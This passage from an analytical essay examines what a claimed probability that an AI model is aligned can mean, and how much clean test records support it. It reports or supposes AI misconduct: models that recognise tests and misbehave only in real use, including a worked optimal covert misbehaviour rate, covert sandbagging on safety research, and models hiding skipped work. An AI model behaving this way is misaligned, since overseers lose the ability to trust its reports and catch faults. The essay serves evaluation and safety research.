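On these assumptions, "95% likely to be aligned" is far too low. But the calculation treats the 1% as known, and other assumptions about misaligned models give very different probabilities from the same clean record.

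| How a misaligned M would behave | Chance that it passes 1,000 tests | Probability that M is aligned after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 99.996% |
| Fails 0.1% of tasks | 37% | 73% |
| Fails 0.01% of tasks | 90% | 53% |
| Always passes tests | 100% | 50% |
| 50% likely to always pass, otherwise fails 1% | 50% | 67% |

If misaligned models always pass, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. In the last row, a misaligned M is about half as likely as an aligned M to have a clean record, so the odds of alignment become 2 to 1.

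Running a million tests would leave that 67% unchanged, because 1,000 tests have already ruled out nearly all the misaligned models that testing can catch. To get from even odds to 95%, a person has to believe, on grounds other than the test results, that no more than about 5% of misaligned models would always pass.

Testers also have to recognise failures. Suppose a misaligned M files false reports in 1% of its tasks and the testers notice only one in ten of them. They would then detect false reports in 0.1% of tasks, so a clean record supports a 73% probability of alignment instead of 99.996%.

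### A model that plans around the tests

Passing tests and misbehaving afterwards doesn't require much intelligence. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut emissions until it ended. Kovařík and colleagues also describe an experiment with digital organisms, in which researchers tried to prevent fast reproduction by measuring it in test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time.

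A model that can plan might do this deliberately. In the coding example, suppose a misaligned assistant gains one point for each insecure program it writes after release. It gains nothing for secure programs, and nothing at all if the company catches it during testing. If it can't tell tests from real work, it has to use the same rate of misbehaviour, p, for both. Its expected score is

(1 − p)^1000 × p × 10,000

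The first part is its chance of passing the tests, and the rest is the expected number of insecure programs it writes afterwards. The best choice of p is 1/1,001. The assistant then has about a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about ten insecure programs. If the odds that the assistant is aligned were even before the tests, a clean record raises the probability to 73%.

If the company ran 10,000 tests instead, a misaligned assistant would lower p to about 1 in 10,000. Its chance of passing would still be about 37%, so the probability of alignment after a clean record would still be 73%. But the company would expect about one insecure program from a misaligned assistant instead of ten, so the assistant would be safer to use.

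This result assumes that the assistant knows roughly how many tests to expect. It would also change if the assistant valued writing a secure program after release even 0.1% as much as writing an insecure one, because its best choice of p would then be zero. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into such simple models, which they use mainly to expose the assumptions behind a safety argument.

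A more realistic model could sometimes tell whether it was being tested. Suppose that one in 100 of M's real tasks contains something no tester could fake, and that a misaligned M misbehaves only when it sees such a sign. It will pass any number of tests and then misbehave in about 100 of its 10,000 real tasks. Suppose instead that tests tend to contain signs that they are tests, while real tasks rarely contain signs that they are real. M's best chance to misbehave is then when it sees no sign of either kind. Some tests will also contain no sign, so additional tests can catch it.

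Current models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about each. A model's score was roughly the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

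A score of 0.89 still leaves many mistakes, but a cautious model can pass without recognising every test if it behaves well whenever it is unsure. Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise tests when asked, and left open how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The scores also depend partly on whose conversations count as real use, since every model they compared judged conversations written by Claude models more natural than those written by others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

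These experiments make it hard to defend the claim that almost no capable misaligned models would always pass tests they can recognise, but they don't measure what share would.

### Limits on the failure rate

On the graded reading, the tests are evidence about M's failure rate. If that rate were 0.3%, M would have only a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound. At a 0.3% failure rate, M would fail about 30 of its 10,000 real tasks.

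The bound doesn't by itself make it 95% likely that M's failure rate is below 0.3%. For that, a person needs a prior, meaning a spread of credence over the possible rates before the tests. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 1,000 passes, it gives these results:

| Claim about M's failure rate | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 99.996% |
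| Below 0.3% | 95% |
| Below 0.1% | 63% |

If "aligned" means failing less than 1% of the time, passing the tests is nearly conclusive evidence of alignment on tasks like those tested. It is much weaker evidence if the threshold is 0.1%.

They provide very little support for the claim that M will fail none of its real tasks. With a uniform prior, the probability of no failure in the next m tasks, after k passes and no failures, is

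(k + 1) / (k + m + 1) = 1,001 / 11,001

or about 9%. Ten times as many tasks give M many more opportunities to fail, and a rate that is too low to show up in 1,000 tests can easily show up in 10,000.

### Whether M could have been perfect

A small change in the prior turns that 9% into 99.9%. Suppose someone begins with a 50% credence that M's failure rate is exactly zero and spreads the other 50% evenly over all the rates. A perfect M is certain to pass everything. An imperfect M with a rate drawn from the uniform prior has a 1 in 1,001 chance of passing 1,000 tasks and a 1 in 11,001 chance of passing 11,000. The probability of no failure in the next 10,000 tasks is therefore

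(0.5 + 0.5/11,001) / (0.5 + 0.5/1,001) = 0.999

The gap arises because only the second person treated perfection as a separate possibility. A uniform prior spreads credence over infinitely many failure rates, so it gives zero probability to any single rate, including a rate of zero. Someone with that prior will never believe that M is perfect, however many tests M passes.

Engineers have a practical reason to consider the possibility that a system has no dangerous faults. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, consider a critical system in a million cars that make three billion trips in total. If the system fails on average once in a billion trips, there is only a 5% chance that it never fails. But if the system has a 90% probability of having no dangerous fault, the probability that it never fails dangerously is at least 90%, however many trips the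 cars make.

The 99.9% is still suspicious. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that a uniform prior only seems cautious. It implies that an imperfect program fails half the time on average. A program that bad would almost certainly fail an early test, so a short clean record makes perfection look nearly certain.

They recommend conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as a 50% probability that the system is perfect, and then works out the most pessimistic prediction compatible with them. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that, in the worst case, all the remaining probability is on a single failure rate.

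For M, that rate is about one in 3,400. A model with this rate has a 75% chance of passing 1,000 tests but only about a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 real tasks without a failure. It fails rarely enough to pass the tests and often enough to fail later. The probability of no failure in the 10,000 real tasks is then

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75^11) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.60

The exponent is 11 because the tests and the real tasks together are 11 times as long as the tests alone.

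| Beliefs before the tests | Probability of no failure in the 10,000 real tasks |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally likely | 9% |
| 50% perfect, otherwise every rate equally likely | 99.9% |
| 50% perfect, otherwise the worst case | 60% |
| 90% perfect, otherwise the worst case | 93% |

In the last two rows, the tests raise the guaranteed figure by only ten and three percentage points respectively, so most of the confidence existed before M took any tests.

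The worst case is less severe over a shorter period. With a 50% credence in perfection, M has at least an 83% chance of getting through its next 1,000 tasks without a failure. If it does, it has at least an 89% chance of getting through the following 1,000. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach, called confidence bootstrapping, for self-driving cars. Operators start with limited use to contain the early risk, and each safe period justifies a stronger prediction about the next.

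One failure can undo all this, because it shows that the program is not perfect. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that after a failure, the worst-case probability of further success falls to zero unless the assessor can also justify some beliefs about how often an imperfect program fails.

Salako and Muhammad also show that more cautious assumptions can require many more tests. Someone with a uniform prior needs 4,602 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program will handle its next 46 tasks. They then kept only the credence that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst within each range. In one version, this raised the requirement to 46,861 tests.

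A 50% credence in perfection is hard to justify for a system as complicated as M, but Strigini and Povyakalo point out that assuming a failure rate very close to zero can give nearly the same result. If we replace "exactly zero" with one failure in ten million tasks, the 99.9% falls only to 99.8%. The customer still needs some reason, apart from the 1,000 tests, to think M is probably that good.

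### Tests that resemble the real work

All these numbers depend on the assumption that M's real tasks come from the same mix as its tests. On the context-relative reading, the speaker has to state that assumption as part of the claim.

Suppose all 1,000 tests used printed invoices, and 10% of the real invoices are handwritten. The tests limit M's failure rate on printed invoices to about 0.3%. They set no limit for handwritten ones, where M might fail every time. The upper bound on its overall rate is therefore

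0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.3%

The overall bound falls to about 0.6% if we assume that M's failure rate on handwritten invoices is at most ten times its rate on printed ones. The customer might accept that assumption after seeing how similar models handle handwriting, but M's own tests can't support it. Adding a few handwritten tests wouldn't help much, because passing ten of them gives an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate for handwritten invoices.

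The tests also have to be independent. If a developer wrote 50 test tasks and reworded each one 20 times, M might treat all 20 versions alike. It would then have passed only 50 separate tests, and the upper bound would be about 6% instead of 0.3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a worse possibility, in which testers generate cases in a flawed way and never produce the inputs on which the system fails. More tests generated that way would provide no further evidence. An assessor has to rule out such explanations for the passes with other evidence.

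### Models that no test can separate

The hardest premise to justify is that M will behave the same way when it isn't in a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about what happens without it. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Testers observe a model in only a finite set of exchanges.
- A model's behaviour can depend on clues about whether it is in a test.
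- At least two of the possible models behave identically in every tested exchange and differently in some others.

Suppose one possible M is honest everywhere and another is honest only in tests. No test of this kind can tell them apart. The probability of any test transcript depends on what the testers do and how M responds, and both are the same in the two cases. Every transcript is therefore equally likely from either model, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no result can favour one over the other. Statisticians say that the tests don't identify which model it is.

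The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. Its relevance therefore depends on whether that assumption is true of real models, which is more plausible when there are clues that a model is being tested. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. The tests always include guard rails beside the lava. One version of the agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes risky shortcuts when it sees too few rails.

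| | Failures in tests | Failures in use, with rails half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava everywhere | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without rails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to follow one rule when told in its instructions that it was being tested and another when told that it was in real use. The model did this without error on new prompts.

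Santos-Grueiro reports that standard training on about 1,500 examples was enough to produce a model that switches between two sets of rules. The result is meant to answer the objection that such a model is unlikely because ordinary training favours simple behaviour. It shows that such models are easy to make on purpose, but it is much weaker evidence that they arise by accident, and the customer needs to know whether that happened with M.

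Making tests more realistic does help. Let I be the amount of information that everything a model observes carries about whether it is in a test. I is 0 if tests and real tasks look exactly alike and about 0.69 if the model can always tell them apart. Let V be the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of action. Santos-Grueiro shows that

V ≤ √(2 × I)

If I is 0, M's overall behaviour must be the same in both settings. But if I is only 0.005, V can be as high as 0.1, so the bound would allow M to pass every test and fail 10% of its real tasks.

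The theorem doesn't make tests worthless, and Santos-Grueiro says so. Evidence that can't identify whether M is aligned can still change the probability that it is. Consider the person who thinks half of misaligned models always pass tests and the other half fail 1% of the time:

| What M is | Before the tests | After 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 50% | 67% |
| Misaligned, fails 1% of tasks | 25% | 0.001% |
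| Misaligned, always passes tests | 25% | 33% |

The tests almost eliminate one kind of misaligned model, which is worth doing. They can't change the 2 to 1 ratio between an aligned M and a misaligned M that always passes, because that ratio comes entirely from the prior. The probability that M is misaligned but always passes rises from 25% to 33%. A customer who worries mainly about scheming should therefore be slightly more worried after the tests, even though M is also more likely to be aligned.

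Changing the ratio requires evidence that would differ between the two models. People could examine the model's internals, or use tests that it can't distinguish from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro favours examining the internals, but acknowledges that current tools may not be good enough to give firm guarantees.

### Failures too rare to count

People who reject the term "aligned" and ask about particular harms need many more tests. Suppose the harm is a security hole that costs $1 million. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on its probability is 0.3% per task, which allows an expected loss of $3,000 per task, while the model saves the customer $1 per task. The customer's limit for a $10 million disaster was a chance of one in 20 million per task, and testers would need about 60 million clean tests to show that the chance is below that.

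In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate how likely a rare behaviour is on the worst prompt in a much larger set. They estimate each test prompt's chance of producing the behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest estimates. For example, if M filed a false report in ten of 10,000 attempts at the same task, that task would have a 0.1% chance of producing one.

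The extrapolation relies on the worst prompt's chance of producing the behaviour rising in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^4 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^3 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, although the first 1,000 might have produced no failures.

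Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of this type, the method underestimated the true value about 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

They also tested misaligned actions by writing 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asking it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They took small samples in which no instructions made the misaligned answer more likely than not, and used them to forecast how often instructions that did would turn up. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

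An error of that size is tolerable when the alternative is to report zero. But the model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in real use. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. A model that recognises tests breaks this assumption, because it could be far less likely to misbehave on a test prompt than on the same kind of task in real use. They also checked forecasts only for sets of prompts up to 1,000 times as large as the test set.

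The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it. Researchers would instead study the model's internals for combinations of features that lead to such behaviour. For example, a catastrophic action might require 20 features to be active together, each of which is active on one input in 100. The chance would be (1/100)^20, or one in 10^40, if the features were independent, but one in 100 if they were always active together, so the estimate depends heavily on understanding how they are related.

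Estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour could help distinguish models that ordinary tests can't separate. Even a deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests will probably fail to recognise one occasionally. Its chance of doing something catastrophic in a test would then be tiny but still much higher than an honest model's, because acts like building a doomsday device don't happen by accident. A sensitive enough estimate could detect that difference without anyone ever seeing the deceptive model make the mistake.

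The method was far from ready when the Alignment Research Center proposed it. In the center's experiments, it had not beaten importance sampling, an established technique in which testers choose inputs that are more likely to cause failures and then correct for that choice. The estimates also apply only to the range of inputs that researchers specify. A deceptive model could wait for an input they can't produce, such as the solution to a code that nobody has broken.

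The table sets out what M's clean record supports on each of the four views, and what else a person has to accept.

| Reading | Event | What 1,000 passes support | Premise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | M is not misaligned | From even odds, anything from 50% to more than 99.99% | How likely a misaligned model is to pass every test |
| Graded | M's failure rate is below a stated threshold | Strong support for a rate below 1%, and much less for one below 0.1% | Real tasks resemble the tests, the results are independent, and the prior is reasonable |
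| Context-relative | M meets a named standard, for named people, in named situations | A claim about situations like those tested | For anything wider, M behaves similarly in the other situations, including when it sees no sign of a test |
| No event | A named harm occurs during the 10,000 tasks | An upper bound of about 0.3% per task, which is too high for a disaster | Testers would recognise the harm, and there is a sound way to estimate chances too small to observe |

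## What a person commits to by stating a number

The person who called M "95% likely to be aligned" may have meant that they were 95% sure M would never file a false report. They may instead have meant that 95% of models trained like M would never file one. If their standard for "aligned" allowed some false reports, they may have meant that M reports honestly on 95% of its tasks.

| What the 95% reports | How to check it | What people should find if it is right |
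|---|---|---|
| A credence about M | Find out whether M ever files a false report, then do the same for the speaker's other 95% forecasts | About 95 of every 100 such forecasts come true |
| A share of models | Train many models the same way and examine each one | About 19 in 20 never file a false report |
| A share of situations | Check a random sample of M's reports | About one report in 20 is false |

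Developers' test scores are closest to the share of situations. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's explanation that a model "safer than its predecessor" is one that "scored better on a set of evals [tests] someone built". Such a share depends heavily on how the tests are scored. If refusals raise the score, a model that refuses every question about suicide will score well, even though it fails people in a crisis.

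A share of models and a credence about M have different implications once a developer trains several models. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a training method always works, and thinks that otherwise it always fails. Ten models trained this way then have a 95% chance of all being aligned. If each training run instead has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all ten are aligned is about 60%. The difference should also affect how a customer reacts to finding that M is misaligned, because a replacement trained the same way would also be misaligned if the method always fails, but would have a 95% chance of being aligned if the runs are independent.

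### The same number can call for opposite decisions

Suppose M saves the customer $8 on each of the 10,000 tasks, a false report costs $200 if nobody catches it, and checking a report costs $50.

If M's success rate is 95%, it will file about 500 false reports. The customer saves $80,000, loses $100,000, and ends up $20,000 worse off. Checking every report would cost far more than M saves, so the customer shouldn't use M.

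Now suppose the 95% is a credence. M is 95% likely to report honestly every time and 5% likely to file a false report every time, because it passed its tests only by recognising them. The expected number of false reports is still 500, and without any checks the expected loss is still $20,000. But the customer can check the first report before relying on it and drop M if it is false. This gives the customer a 95% chance of saving $80,000, minus the cost of one check. The average gain is almost $76,000, so the customer should use M.

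The low-effort check works only because a dishonest M reveals its dishonesty immediately. It would not detect a schemer that waits for a valuable opportunity.

### The clarity test

Decision analysts use the clarity test to check whether an event is definite enough to carry a probability. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of the field, asked people to imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future but won't make judgement calls. An event passes the test if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without asking what the speaker meant.

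"M will be aligned next year" fails the test because the clairvoyant would have to ask whose values count and how many mistakes are too many. "M will break the developer's written rules in at most 100 of the 10,000 tasks" nearly passes. The clairvoyant might still ask whether leaving an embarrassing figure out of a summary breaks the rules, and the speaker could answer by naming a panel to decide.

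"M is scheming" could count as an event with a probability if the speaker defines scheming precisely and there are facts about M's goals, even if no human could ever check the forecast.

In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay that called current AIs "pretty misaligned", Ryan Greenblatt made a forecast that comes fairly close to passing the clairvoyant test. He gave about 70% to the problems it describes being greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer being among the top few obstacles to usefulness, and about 45% to their being virtually eliminated. He specified that the work must be as hard for future models as his own tasks were for the models he used, and similarly difficult to check, autonomous, and far from Anthropic's main use cases. A clairvoyant would still need to know how large a reduction counts as "great".

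### Scoring a forecast

If people can agree in April 2027 on whether the great reduction happened, they can score the 70%. The usual method comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who published it in 1950. Write p for the forecast and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. The 70% would score 0.09 if the reduction happened and 0.49 if it didn't.

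The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If someone's credence is q and they announce p, their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. Suppose a salesperson is 80% sure that M will meet some standard. Announcing 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while exaggerating to 95% raises it to 0.1825, which is worse. Some scoring rules favor exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, announcing 100% would give an expected penalty of 0.20, against 0.32 for the honest 80%.

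A 95% forecast scores 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025, a much worse score, if it doesn't. Even a good forecaster will get the worse score on one in 20 such forecasts, so people need many forecasts to tell skill from luck.

Coherence is much easier to check than accuracy. Virtually eliminating a problem also greatly reduces it, so the probability of the first must not exceed the probability of the second. Greenblatt's 45% for the first and 70% for the second are coherent. If he had swapped them, readers could have spotted the mistake without waiting a year. But one person can give 95% to "M is aligned" and 5% to "M is not aligned", another can give 5% and 95%, and both are coherent. If nobody can tell which outcome occurred, there is no o to put into the formula, and neither person can score better than the other.

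A standard argument for coherence is that a bookmaker could sell someone whose probabilities are incoherent a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. That argument also depends on somebody settling the bets.

### Betting on something people can settle

A partial remedy is to forecast a discovery, such as investigators publishing convincing evidence within two years that M is scheming. But the chance of a discovery depends on how good the investigators are as well as on whether M is scheming. Suppose Ana thinks M is 5% likely to be a schemer and that investigators would expose a schemer 40% of the time. Ben thinks M is 30% likely to be one but that they would expose it only 5% of the time. Ignoring false alarms, Ana should give a discovery a 2% chance and Ben should give it 1.5%, even though Ben thinks M is six times as likely to be a schemer as Ana does.

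The terms of such a bet also need to be precise. If two people had bet in January 2026 on whether anyone would catch a leading model scheming that year, both would think they had won after OpenAI's November findings about GPT-6 Astra. One would point to the model's covert underperformance on safety research, and the other to the lack of evidence that this was strategic.

A forecast of an audit's verdict specifies who will judge and when, but the verdict depends on what the auditor gets to see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal report alone, and expected different terms to govern METR's future reviews. Someone who bet that METR would agree with Anthropic again next year would be betting partly on those terms. Developers can also mix in deliberately misaligned models, ask auditors for a probability on each, and score the answers, because the developers know the truth,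 but good scores would show only that the auditors can find planted faults.

Named incidents are the easiest to settle, and reviewers already use them as evidence. Reviewing Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 in March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. But a bet on "no serious incident with any version of Opus 4.6 by March" would have paid the wrong person, because Anthropic didn't yet know about the January break-in by an early version. (That happened in a security test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR.)

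Scores also distinguish poorly between forecasts of very rare disasters. If no disaster happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.00000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the first forecast is a hundred times the second.

### Greenblatt and Barak

About two weeks before Greenblatt's essay, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, published *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), in which he wrote that models were becoming more aligned on several measures as they became more capable. The two essays do not necessarily give a high and a low estimate of the same thing.

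Barak and Greenblatt agree about scheming. Barak wrote that "we do not see very significant scheming or collusion in models", and called this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far. Greenblatt didn't think the behaviour he saw came from coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage, though he warned that its causes could produce schemers later. When Barak commented on Greenblatt's essay, someone replied to him, agreeing that current AIs were very unlikely to be scheming.

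Much of the remaining gap is about what counts as misaligned. In a reply to readers of his essay, Barak suggested treating a model as aligned if it generally follows the intent of its instructions, including its developer's policies. He would call a model "somewhat misaligned" if it pursues a related but wrong target, such as sounding confident when it isn't, and completely misaligned if it covertly pursues its own long-term goals. Greenblatt's complaints about models overselling unfinished work fit the middle category well. In the essay, Barak also lists dishonesty and cheating on tasks among the unsolved problems, and argues that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the rising stakes.

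Even a single observation can count for or against alignment, depending on the standard used. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 often left out parts of a large job without saying so, but typically admitted it at once when asked. Someone who counts only false answers to direct questions as dishonest would call the model honest, while someone who expects a worker to volunteer these omissions would not.

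Greenblatt and Barak do seem to disagree about some facts. Greenblatt thinks AIs are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it, especially when the work is hard to check. If so, some of the improvement Barak sees could be only in appearance. Barak accepts a gap between observed and actual alignment but doesn't think it is unlimited. Experts could test this by spending several weeks checking finished jobs from successive models, counting the skipped work that the models didn't disclose, and seeing whether that count falls as fast as violations on ordinary benchmarks.

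They also differ in how much they expect from using one model to check another. Barak's optimism depends on models not colluding. Greenblatt describes reviewers that fail without collusion, because another model's write-up persuades them that the model succeeded. In a few cases, this happened even after he told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

Other readers of Barak's essay raised separate objections. One disputed the evidence and thought that nobody should be more than 90% confident that current models are "actually" aligned, since people have no reliable way to detect misalignment. Another called current systems catastrophically misaligned, but meant that things would go terribly if people let such a system develop itself for a long time and then choose the future. Barak was describing how models behave today, so he and this reader could both be right, because they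 are talking about different events.

### "Very low" and "low"

Companies often state risk in words, which are even harder to score than numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain and chose "low" out of caution.

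Uncertainty is a legitimate reason to raise an estimate. Suppose a company's analysis puts some risk at 0.1%, and an incident then convinces the company that there is a 10% chance the analysis is badly wrong and the risk is really 3%. Its overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3%, or about 0.4%. If the company published these numbers, a reader could see that the original analysis hadn't changed and that doubt about it accounted for the increase. A change from "very low" to "low" doesn't show how much the estimate rose.

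A verbal rating can also stay the same while the risk goes up. In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low", but higher than for earlier models.

Mowshowitz found no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", and was inclined to choose "medium". But he noted that the total risk can't be "very low", because it includes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rated "low".

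Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. Anthropic concludes that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and supports this with four narrower claims, two worded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each is the probability a person starting at 50% would reach from that line of evidence alone. If the four lines of evidence are independent, the combined probability is about 0.6%. If they all repeat the same information, it stays around 15%. Some readers might call either figure "very unlikely".

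Later discoveries can still correct a verbal rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report downgraded a verdict from February after the company found that the filters had been off for eleven months. But nobody can calculate how wrong the February verdict was, because it had no number.

### A range instead of a number

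Some philosophers and statisticians think a rational person's opinion can be an imprecise probability, which is a range, such as 30% to 90%, with no single best number inside it. An imprecise probability seems to suit a vague event such as M's being aligned, where the probability could be anything from 30% to 90% depending on how people classify borderline cases.

Weak evidence can also produce a range. M's clean record, for example, supports anything from 50% to 99.99%, depending on what is assumed about misaligned models. The customer needs to know whether a range comes from an unclear definition, which a clear one would narrow, or from weak evidence, in which case only better evidence about misaligned models would narrow it.

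Suppose the customer will use M only if it is at least 80% likely to be aligned. They can't decide based on "30% to 90%". "30% if borderline cases don't count as aligned, and 90% if they do" is more helpful, since customers often know whether they can accept a borderline case. An expected degree of alignment would give them one number, but would hide that choice. The range also implies exact boundaries at 30% and 90%, where a vague event probably has no sharper boundary than anywhere else. Listing a number for each definition avoids this problem.

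Ranges are also harder to score. A forecaster who answers "0 to 100%" every time is never wrong, and whoever sets a penalty for wide ranges has to decide how much caution is worth. A range therefore suits a clear event with poor evidence better than a vague event, for which a forecaster can give several precise statements instead.

### Two complete statements about M

With a uniform prior, M's clean record makes it about 95% likely that M will fail no more than 30 of the 10,000 real tasks. Someone with that prior could say:

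> I give a 95% probability that M will break the developer's written rules in no more than 30 of the customer's 10,000 tasks between 1 January and 31 March 2027. By M I mean its current weights, running with this customer's instructions and tools, and by the rules I mean the rules as they stand today. Three named reviewers will read every record by 30 June, and a task counts as a failure if at least two of them judge that M broke the rules. I am assuming that the real tasks come from the same mix as the test tasks, and that M behaves the same way on both.

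The same person could make a separate statement about scheming:

> I am 90% confident that M's current weights, under any instructions, do not have the goal of gaining power for M or other AIs and did not behave well in training for the sake of such a goal. A mixed case counts as scheming if M would sabotage work to further that goal when sure of getting away with it. I base this number on how I think training like M's usually turns out, and the 1,000 tests hardly affect it. Nobody may ever settle whether M is scheming, so I also give a forecast that people can score. I think investigators would expose such a goal, if it existed, one time in five, so I am 98% confident that by 31 December 2028 neither the developer nor a named auditor with access to the weights will publish evidence of one that at least two of the three reviewers accept.
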